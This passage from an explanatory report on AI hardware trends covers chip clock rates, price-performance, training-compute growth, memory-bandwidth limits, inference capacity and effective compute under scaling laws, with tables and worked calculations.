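| August 2001 | 10 GHz from the Pentium 4 design | 3.8 GHz | 2.6 | Grevstad |
| March 2002 | 30 GHz in 2010 | About 3.5 GHz | 9 | Route Fifty |
| 2002 | 15 GHz in 2010 | About 3.5 GHz | 4 | IT World Canada |

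Clock rates nearly doubled every two years in the 1990s. At that pace, they would have risen from 1.5 GHz in 2000 to 48 GHz by 2010. Gelsinger, who forecast 20 to 30 GHz, therefore expected a slowdown, but he greatly underestimated it. Intel's fastest desktop chips reached 6 GHz in short bursts in 2023.

His other forecasts for 2010 were much more accurate. He predicted a billion transistors, and Intel sold a desktop processor with about 1.2 billion that year. He also predicted a trillion operations per second. Intel's desktop chips fell short of that, but the GTX 580 exceeded it at 1.54 GHz by using many units in parallel.

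### Parallel units, matrix units and shorter numbers

Gelsinger's paper also explains the move to parallel units. His colleague Fred Pollack had observed that doubling the area of a single processor made it only about 1.4 times as fast. Using the doubled area for two ordinary processors instead comes close to doubling the speed, if the work can be split between them. Neural network computations split well because they are mostly matrix multiplications, in which a chip can calculate thousands of output numbers independently.

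Since 2017 Nvidia has built chips with units that multiply small blocks of a matrix with one instruction. This means the chip uses less of its time and area for fetching instructions and holding intermediate results. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that these units, using a slightly shortened number format, were on average about 5 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. The gain was 8-fold with 16-bit numbers, 13-fold with 8-bit integers and 18-fold with 4-bit integers. At the usual doubling time of 2.3 years for 32-bit speed, an 18-fold gain equals almost ten years of progress.

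But designers can add matrix units only once, and the gain from shorter numbers runs out. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings. If each doubles the speed, the total gain is 8-fold, and only two halvings remain before a number has a single bit. Accuracy usually suffers before then, and developers often train at higher precision than they use to run the finished model. Epoch AI also found that past formats took three to four years to spread.

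| Source of speed | Gain so far | Can the gain recur? |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors | Doubled about every two years at Intel, 1971–2000 | Yes, until manufacturers reach physical or cost limits |
| Higher clock rate | 50-fold in the 1990s, 1.3-fold from GTX 580 to H100 | Hardly, since voltage stopped falling |
| More parallel units | 33-fold from GTX 580 to H100 | Yes, as long as transistor counts grow and the work divides |
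| Matrix units | About 5-fold | No, though designers can still refine them |
| Shorter numbers | Up to 2-fold per halving | At most two more halvings below 4 bits |
| More chips | 1.6-fold a year in leading AI supercomputers | Yes, while buyers can find money, power and chips |

The figure for growth in the number of chips comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also reports that speed per chip rises 1.6-fold a year. Together, the two increases make the leading systems about 2.5 times as fast each year. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 the AI company xAI was building one with 200,000.

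### What a dollar buys

Price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys, depends heavily on which operations one counts. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, compared rental prices for two Nvidia chips and found that the A100 (2020) offered only 5% more 32-bit FLOP per dollar than the V100 (2017). With matrix units and 16-bit numbers, Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s and the V100 at 125 trillion. At the same rental prices, $2.94 an hour for the A100 and $2.48 for the V100, the A100 offers about twice as many of these 16-bit operations per dollar.

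William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that computer performance had improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times over calculation by hand, depending on the standard used. Lohn and Musser cite estimates that computing per dollar has doubled every 2.3 years on average since the 1940s. Epoch AI has since made three estimates for GPUs and other AI chips.

| Estimate | Sample | Operations counted | Doubling time |
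|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPU models from 2006–2021, each counted once | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips from 2010–2023, each counted once | 32-bit | 2.1 years (90% interval 1.6–2.9) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips sold in 2023–2025, weighted by spending | Any format, multiplied by its number of bits | 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4–2.3) |

The intervals of the last two estimates overlap, so we can't conclude from them that progress has sped up. The 2022 estimate covers GPUs in general, but its subset of 26 GPUs used in machine learning also gave 2.1 years. Counting only 32-bit operations leaves out most of the speed that AI chips gained from matrix units. By that measure, the best value in the 2023 study was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX.

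For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same, which removes most of the gain from shorter formats. Some gain remains for chips such as Nvidia's GB300, which does 4-bit operations more than twice as fast as 8-bit ones.

Weighting by spending makes the estimate reflect what buyers choose. Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025, but accounted for only $1.6 billion of about $60 billion in spending. It was on sale by the third quarter of 2024, so a series tracking the best-value chip would have been flat from then until the end of 2025. The weighted average more than doubled over that period as spending shifted to Blackwell. Epoch AI also prices Google's chips at what Google pays its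 manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

The figure of 49% a year also depends on how one measures the trend. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, or only 40% a year. A longer comparison supports the higher rate. The GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar that Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, which is 49% a year over nine years. But the P100 had no matrix units, and excluding a one-off fivefold gain from adding them leaves about 25% a year.

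Over ten years, growth of 49% a year multiplies the computing power a dollar buys by 54, while the 2022 doubling time of 2.5 years multiplies it by 16. The higher rate is a reasonable guide to the next chip generation or two, if memory prices allow it. The lower rate is safer for a ten-year forecast because it rests on 15 years of data and reflects less of the one-off gains.

### From one chip to a training run

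Training compute is the money spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. With price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year, training compute should grow 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate of 5-fold since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. The match is only a loose check, because the series cover different years and price-performance growth of 1.39-fold a year would have given 4.9-fold, which fits just as well.

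One can also divide the growth in training compute into computing power and time. The computing power used for frontier training runs grows about 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. If total training compute grows 5-fold a year, the remaining factor of about 2 has to come from longer runs and from getting more out of each chip. Neither can continue indefinitely. If three-month runs doubled in length every year, they would take two years after three doublings, and a competitor who started later with better chips could finish first.

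Spending also has limits. If the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year, it would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in five and a half years. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money to keep expanding.

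### Forecasts of training compute

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the best-known early estimate of growth in training compute in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. For the underlying analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, they counted the operations in each model where they could. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that GPUs ran at a third of their peak speed. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

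Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years, though they did not commit to an end date. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. They expected cost to limit it eventually, but that limit looked far away, because the largest training runs at the time used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

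Growth in training compute had already begun to slow. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that used the most compute in 2020, took 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train, while Lohn and Musser put the trend line at 20,000 for that date. (A petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, what a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day.) Epoch AI later dated the slowdown to about 2018 and estimated subsequent growth of 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9), compared with more than 11-fold on the OpenAI trend.

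Some of the fast early growth came from two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used unusual amounts of compute to simulate games. Epoch AI still found a slowdown after excluding them. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could expand them quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

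In 2022, Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated what the largest training run would cost if the OpenAI trend continued. They used Google's rental price of about $450 per petaFLOPS-day and assumed that chips ran at full speed. The cost would have matched that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and exceeded annual US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed US GDP by May 2027, because demand for compute was doubling seven times as fast.

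Lohn and Musser concluded that the 3.4-month doubling in training compute would end within two or three years at the latest, and it did. But they also wrote that it had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, although their figures put GPT-3 more than five times below the trend line. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and less on extra compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* went further and reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Training compute instead kept growing 4- to 5-fold a year, which was slow enough to stay affordable. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would have cost $2.6 billion at Lohn and Musser's price.

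Epoch AI's slower trend has a better record. In May 2024 its researchers started from GPT-3 and applied growth of 4-fold a year, which gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute for GPT-4, against an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. But they had fitted that growth rate to data that included GPT-4, so this was not a fair test. Their estimates using only data from before GPT-3 ranged from 3.2- to 6.9-fold a year, which puts GPT-4 between 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

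They also recommended 4- to 5-fold annual growth as a baseline for the future, which can be tested against Grok 4, a model that was not in their data. Starting from Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, the baseline gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025.

| Trend | Training compute on trend | Largest known run | Trend divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 6 |
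| OpenAI, extended to July 2025 | 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 1,100 |
| Epoch AI, for July 2025 | 4.5–6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 0.9–1.3 |

The last row covers a single model over 19 months, and that model's compute is an estimate. Forecasts over a decade will probably be less accurate.

### The supply of chips and the limits to 2030

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, as Nvidia sold H100s to meet the surge in demand after ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Google's supplier Broadcom doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch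 AI's *Data Insights*.

The total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. This is faster than recent growth in sales because the stock started so small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate. Training compute cannot then keep growing 5-fold a year indefinitely, because if runs stay the same length, the largest one will need twice as large a share of the world's chips each year. If that share started at 2%, it would reach 100% in under six years.

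A single company's computing power can still grow faster than the world's total for a while. OpenAI's grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. Power was the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Chip production would allow 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and training data would allow 2 × 10³⁰. Latency, the time chips spend waiting for signals from one another, was the loosest limit, at 3 × 10³¹.

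Grok 4 used 1/400 of the compute that the power limit allows, and power is the lowest of the four limits, so no known run has tested any of them. Data centre construction gives early evidence about the power limit. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. Running at 40% of its peak for 100 days, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. A run at the power limit, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, needs about 39 times as much. Epoch AI found that the record computing power for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site could reach the required size around the end of 2029.

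Known plans fall short of that rate. Two more doublings would bring the record to 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2, should reach only 3.7 million by then. Developers may still announce larger sites, since a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build. They may also spread a single run over several sites.

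Electricity demand adds to the difficulty. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site in late 2026 would be followed by an eight-gigawatt site in late 2029. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory has also tightened chip supply since 2024. The 2030 estimate is still possible, but only if builders sustain a faster expansion than they have announced so far.

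## Why storage and speed do not combine into one trend

Peak FLOP/s is a chip's speed when it never has to wait for data. In practice, chips often have to wait, because a processor can only calculate with numbers that have already arrived from memory, and memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than peak speed. How fast a program will run in ten years therefore depends on both trends and on how much arithmetic the program does for each byte it moves, a ratio called arithmetic intensity.

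### The roofline model

The roofline model, which Samuel Williams and colleagues published in 2009, turns this ratio into a speed limit:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The limit rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the chip uses all of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which just fits into the 80 gigabytes of an H100. For every token, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes and does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. For a single user, the two limits are:

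- bandwidth: 3.35 terabytes per second / 70 gigabytes = about 48 tokens per second
- arithmetic: 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second / 140 billion = about 14,000 tokens per second

The user gets at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time because the program does 2 operations per byte read from memory, while the H100 needs 591 to keep them busy (1,980 trillion operations per second / 3.35 trillion bytes per second). A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would serve this user no faster.

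### Serving many users at once

Operators raise the number of operations per byte by batching, which means processing many users' requests together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for one token of every request, so *B* simultaneous requests give 2*B* operations per byte. At about 295 requests, reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic.

| Requests at once | Operations per byte | Tokens per second, all users | Share of peak FLOP/s |
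|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 60 | 1,440 | 10% |
| 295 | 590 | 14,000 | 100% |
| 600 | 1,200 | 14,000 | 100% |

The table leaves out stored context, the intermediate results that the chip keeps for every token so far in each request to avoid recalculating them. A model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers, or about 0.16 megabytes per token at 8 bits per number.

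The weights leave only 10 gigabytes free on the H100. If 295 requests shared that space, each could have about 200 tokens of context, a paragraph or two. With 2,000 tokens each, only 30 requests fit. The chip then produces about 1,260 tokens per second, 9% of what its arithmetic speed would allow. That rate is slightly below the table's figure for 30 requests because the chip also has to read the stored context for every new token. Batching doesn't reduce this reading, since each request has its own context.

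Nvidia's H200 shows how much better memory alone can increase output. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* explains that the H200 uses the same silicon as the H100, with more and faster memory but no additional FLOP/s. In the worked case, its 141 gigabytes of memory leave 71 free, enough for 216 requests of 2,000 tokens. With a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, it would produce about 7,400 tokens per second, nearly six times as many as the H100.

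Wing VC reports a smaller gain, of up to 1.9-fold, for a 70-billion-weight Llama model. One likely reason is that real servers also process prompts, which the H200 does no faster. An operator can also free up memory by splitting one copy of the weights across eight H100s, leaving room for about 217 requests per chip. But those chips have to exchange intermediate results in every layer, so the links between them could also become a limit.

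Larger batches also slow each user down, as Tom's Hardware notes in an article on a benchmark for AI servers. In the worked case, a lone user of the H200 gets 68 tokens per second, while each of 216 users gets 34. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off with limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency. For each cost per token, the model searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing the work among chips to find the highest speed each user can get. A chip therefore has a curve of speeds and costs rather than a single inference speed.

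Unlike output tokens, a prompt's tokens are all available from the start, so the chip can process them together. A 2,000-token prompt gives about 4,000 operations per byte of weights, well above the 591 that the H100 needs. Arithmetic usually limits this stage, which engineers call prefill, while memory usually limits decode, the token-by-token writing that follows.

Gholami, Yao and colleagues measured this difference on an Intel server processor in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). They compared BERT-Base, a language model that processes a whole text at once, with GPT-2, which generates one token at a time. The two models have nearly the same size and layout and need similar amounts of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length tested because it moved far more data per operation. They served one request at a time, the least favourable case for GPT-2.

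### The memory wall

The computer scientist John Ousterhout warned in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors, and in 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the memory wall. Suppose a processor does one operation per cycle and finds 80% of its data in a small, fast memory on the chip. Every fifth operation then has to fetch data from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, and DRAM handles one at a time, requests arrive faster than DRAM can handle them, so a faster processor would spend more time waiting and would not finish the work sooner.

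Gholami and colleagues measured how far processors and memory had diverged over 20 years of server hardware.

| Quantity | Growth per two years | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 3.0× | 73% | 1.3 years | 60,000× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 26% | 2.9 years | 100× |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 1.4× | 18% | 4.1 years | 30× |

By these figures, a program had to do about 600 times as much arithmetic per byte at the end of the period as at the start to keep a processor busy.

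This overstates the problem for neural networks, because part of the growth in FLOP/s came from using shorter numbers, which also take up fewer bytes. The H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed, and each 16-bit weight takes two bytes instead of one, so the balance point is 295 requests in both formats.

In Epoch AI's 2023 trends, 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1, so the ratio between them doubled about every 5 years, compared with about every 2.2 years in the data of Gholami and colleagues. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, is closer to Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia rates it at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and its memory delivers 22 terabytes per second. With 4-bit weights, its balance point is about 570 requests, roughly twice that of the H100 four years earlier.

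Gholami and colleagues warned that the gap would soon make larger models very hard to train. Training compute has kept growing about 5-fold a year since then, although the memory wall has made large training runs harder to engineer.

### Two exponentials do not add up to one

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If a part that takes a fraction *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast, then

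speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at one half, even infinitely fast arithmetic would only double the speed of the job.

The same reasoning applies when both parts improve at different rates. Suppose a job spends 50 seconds on arithmetic and then 50 seconds moving data. If arithmetic gets 3.0 times as fast every two years and data movement 1.6 times, the job speeds up as follows.

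| Year | Arithmetic (seconds) | Moving data (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Speed-up over the last two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 16.7 | 31.3 | 47.9 | 2.09× |
| 4 | 5.6 | 19.5 | 25.1 | 1.91× |
| 6 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 14.1 | 1.78× |
| 8 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 1.70× |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.66× |

Both parts improve at constant rates, but the job as a whole does not. At any moment, its logarithmic growth rate is the average of the two parts' rates, weighted by the time each part takes:

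growth rate of the job = (share of time on arithmetic × growth rate of arithmetic) + (share of time on data × growth rate of data movement)

The faster part takes up a shrinking share of the time, so the speed-up tends towards 1.6. If the job also needs data from other chips, the speed-up eventually tends towards 1.4.

A forecaster who extrapolated the 2.09-fold gain from the first two years would expect the job to run about 1,570 times as fast after 20 years. The actual speedup would be about 220-fold, so the forecast would be seven times too high even though neither component trend had changed.

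If a machine moves data and calculates at the same time, its speed depends only on the slower activity, and the trend breaks more sharply. Suppose arithmetic at first takes nine times as long as data movement. The job then speeds up by 73% a year for seven years, because data always arrives in time. After that, data movement takes longer and growth drops to 26% a year. A forecaster who had tracked only the job's speed for those seven years could not predict the change, but one with separate records of arithmetic speed and bandwidth could.

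These calculations assume that the job stays the same for decades, but programmers redesign it to use less of whatever is scarce. Gholami and colleagues describe a training method that discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. This cuts the memory for those results by up to a factor of five, with only 20% more arithmetic. They also report that developers can store a finished model's weights in 4 bits each with little loss of accuracy, which makes the model up to eight times smaller and faster.

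Programs have therefore sped up more than the fixed job in the table would have, though some of these savings, such as shorter weights, eventually run out.

### Utilisation and the limits on training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a program achieves. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that manufacturers' data sheets list peak speeds. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* quotes SemiAnalysis's view that real workloads almost never reach them. Utilisation depends on software as well as memory, since a program tuned for one chip can leave much of another chip's peak speed unused.

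Training uses a larger share of a chip's peak speed than text generation does, because it processes many long texts together. Meta's 2024 technical report on Llama 3 gives 43% utilisation on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, with the same amount of text per training step. From 40%, better engineering can raise speed at most 2.5-fold, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A forecaster should therefore not extrapolate improvements in utilisation as a continuing trend.

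Data movement makes high utilisation harder to maintain as training runs grow. Epoch AI's hardware dataset lists separate bandwidths for a chip's own memory, links within a server and links between servers. Nvidia's A100 can do about 190 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to get one byte from its own memory, about 520 if the byte comes from another chip in the same server, and about 12,400 if it comes from another server.

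A rough calculation shows how this limits training. Developers often divide the chips into groups, each with a complete copy of the model and a different part of the training text. After each step, the groups exchange corrections to the weights to keep the copies identical. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, and a common way of exchanging corrections sends about 4 bytes per weight. A group that processes *b* tokens per step therefore does 1.5*b* operations per byte sent. It needs about 8,300 tokens per step to reach 12,400 operations per byte.

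Llama 3 trained on 16 million tokens per step, which would be enough for about 1,900 such groups. If a developer adds more groups, each one gets fewer tokens and spends more time waiting for the network. Using more tokens per step helps only up to a point, after which the extra tokens add little to what the model learns in each step. The developer can also put more chips in each group, but chips in the same group need to exchange intermediate results in every layer.

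Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph modelled these constraints in their 2024 paper *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. Under their baseline assumptions, utilisation in a three-month run begins to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are infeasible even at low utilisation, because signals take too long to pass through the layers and between the chips.

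The lower threshold is about 20 times the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. If the compute of the largest runs grows 5-fold a year from July 2025, they would reach it around mid-2027. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's result depends strongly on how much text a developer can usefully process in each training step. If that amount keeps growing with model size, or if developers can build models with fewer and wider layers, much larger runs become possible.

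Their result also affects the 2030 forecast. The largest run that the expected power supply would allow, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is 20 times the size at which utilisation starts to fall. Assuming that chips run at 40% of peak is reasonable today but may be too optimistic for a run of that size, and lower utilisation would mean less training from the same power.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

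AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks such as programming, make heavier demands on memory because they work through many steps and refer back to a long history at each one. According to SemiAnalysis, these histories fill the high-bandwidth memory of AI chips, so operators have to move some of them to ordinary DRAM or flash drives.

In the 70-billion-weight example, cheap storage saves a large amount of arithmetic. A history of 262,000 tokens takes up 43 gigabytes, which a flash drive that delivers 10 gigabytes per second can load in about 4 seconds. Recalculating it from the text would take an H100 or H200 at least 64 seconds, even at peak speed.

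Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in October 2026 to compare chips on such work. The *Changelog* for its hardware dataset defines the index as a chip's modelled capacity for long-context inference, relative to Nvidia's GB300. The index combines the demands of prefill and decode for four model designs, at theoretical speeds from 50 to 400 tokens per second per request. Speeds are weighted logarithmically, so the range from 50 to 100 counts as much as the range from 200 to 400.

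The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* describes a modelled workload in which each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The index estimates how many of these requests a chip can serve at once. Its inputs are arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, the speed of links between chips, and support for number formats with fewer bits.

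A simpler count for decode on a single chip shows how these inputs interact. Let *M* be the chip's memory, *R* its bandwidth and *P* its peak FLOP/s. The weights take up *W* bytes and each request's context *K* bytes. Each user must receive *v* tokens per second, and each token takes *F* operations. Then

number of requests = the smallest of (*M* − *W*)/*K*, (*R*/*v* − *W*)/*K* and *P*/(*v* × *F*)

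The next table applies this to the 70-billion-weight model with 262,000 tokens of context, at 50 tokens per second. The fractions are averages over many chips.

| Limit | Requests per H200 | Requests per GB300 | GB300 divided by H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 1.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 48 | 121 | 2.5 |

Bandwidth is the tightest limit on both chips. The GB300 has only 1.67 times the bandwidth of the H200 but serves 3.5 times as many requests, because both chips have to read the same 70 gigabytes of weights for each token, which leaves the GB300 much more bandwidth for context.

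The links between chips change the result again. If operators spread this model's weights over eight H200s or 72 GB300s, each chip holds few of them, and the GB300's advantage drops to 1.8-fold. The larger group helps much more with a model that has a trillion 8-bit weights. After storing the weights, each chip has 16 gigabytes left for context in a group of eight H200s and 274 gigabytes in a group of 72 GB300s. Operators can connect more than eight H200s, but only over slower links between servers.

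### Why inference capacity grew faster than compute

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures compare all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier. At those rates, inference capacity doubles in about 5.5 months and computing capacity in about 8.7.

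Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the estimated inference capacity but only 50% of the peak compute. Per unit of peak compute, they had 2.7 times the inference capacity of the other chips combined. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of one H200.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow because later generations are unlikely to bring such a large improvement. It estimates the gain from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next platform, at about 2.2-fold. The slowdown is already visible in sales. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. Forecasters who extended the 4.6-fold growth would be treating the change from one chip generation to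 the next as a permanent trend.

Epoch AI checked the model against real throughput for the GB300 running the language model Kimi K3, and the chip achieved about half the modelled value. A shortfall of half on every chip would not affect growth estimates, but older chips may fall short by less because operators have had longer to tune software for them. If the H200 reached 70% of its modelled capacity and the GB300 only 50%, the real advantage of the GB300 would be 5.7-fold instead of eightfold. A check on one chip with one language model can't show how the shortfall varies between chips, so the 4.6-fold figure is a more reliable estimate of what the hardware could do than of what operators get from it. The 90% interval does not cover this uncertainty, since it reflects only the number and mix of chips.

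### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

An H100-equivalent measures a chip by its FLOP/s alone, so an H200 counts as one even though it can serve almost twice as many users as an H100. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 by 8-bit speed. A million H100-equivalents could mean a million H200s or 400,000 GB300s. By Epoch AI's inference index, the GB300s would have 3.2 times the H200s' total capacity for long agent tasks. For a training run limited by arithmetic, the two groups would be roughly equal.

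The GB300's advantage over the H200 depends on what one measures.

| Measure | GB300 divided by H200 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1.67 | Nvidia's specifications |
| Memory capacity | 2.0 | Nvidia's specifications |
| Peak 8-bit speed | 2.5 | Nvidia's specifications |
| Long-context inference per chip, modelled | 8 | Epoch AI |
| Coding agents per megawatt, measured | Up to 20 | NVIDIA |

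The last figure comes from a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting targets for speed and waiting time. Requests average about 27,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the context in Epoch AI's index. The 20-fold figure is also the best result Nvidia chose to report, for one model and one set of speed targets.

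Any single hardware index thus assumes a particular workload, even if it doesn't name one. FLOP/s suits large training runs, if the forecaster also allows for utilisation, but the cost of serving agents depends more on memory and the links between chips. This matters for forecasts of AI use because Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply. An index also becomes outdated when the workload changes. Epoch AI's index would have been a poor guide to the short chatbot conversations of 2023, and later agents may need yet another mix of hardware.

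Chip makers have started to build separate chips for different parts of the work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) found that the amount of arithmetic agents need for each unit of memory bandwidth and capacity varies widely with the task and the model, and predicts that data centres will combine several kinds of hardware. Its example is Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with high arithmetic throughput and memory that is cheaper and slower than HBM. The chip provides many FLOP/s for its price, but its slower memory would make it a poor choice for decode.

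## Effective compute: how much less hardware the same result needs

A better training method can substitute for more chips. Suppose a method from 2020 needs 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a language model of a certain quality, and a method from 2023 needs only 10²³. A developer who switches to the newer method gains as much as one who keeps the old method and buys ten times the computing power. Researchers express this gain as an efficiency multiplier:

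efficiency multiplier = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs, for equal performance

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 2023 method has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the 2020 method. This multiplier of 10 is defined only for a given reference method and measure of performance, and estimates differ partly because researchers choose these differently.

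### Loss, model size and data

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of a text. If the model assigned probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted a formula for loss, known as a scaling law:

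*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the fitted constants as *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, so training compute is roughly 6*ND*.

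GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The table compares it with two smaller models for which the formula predicts the same loss.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Balanced model | 15 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.14 | 0.17 | 2.00 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
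| Small model | 7 billion | 3.2 trillion | 0.18 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |

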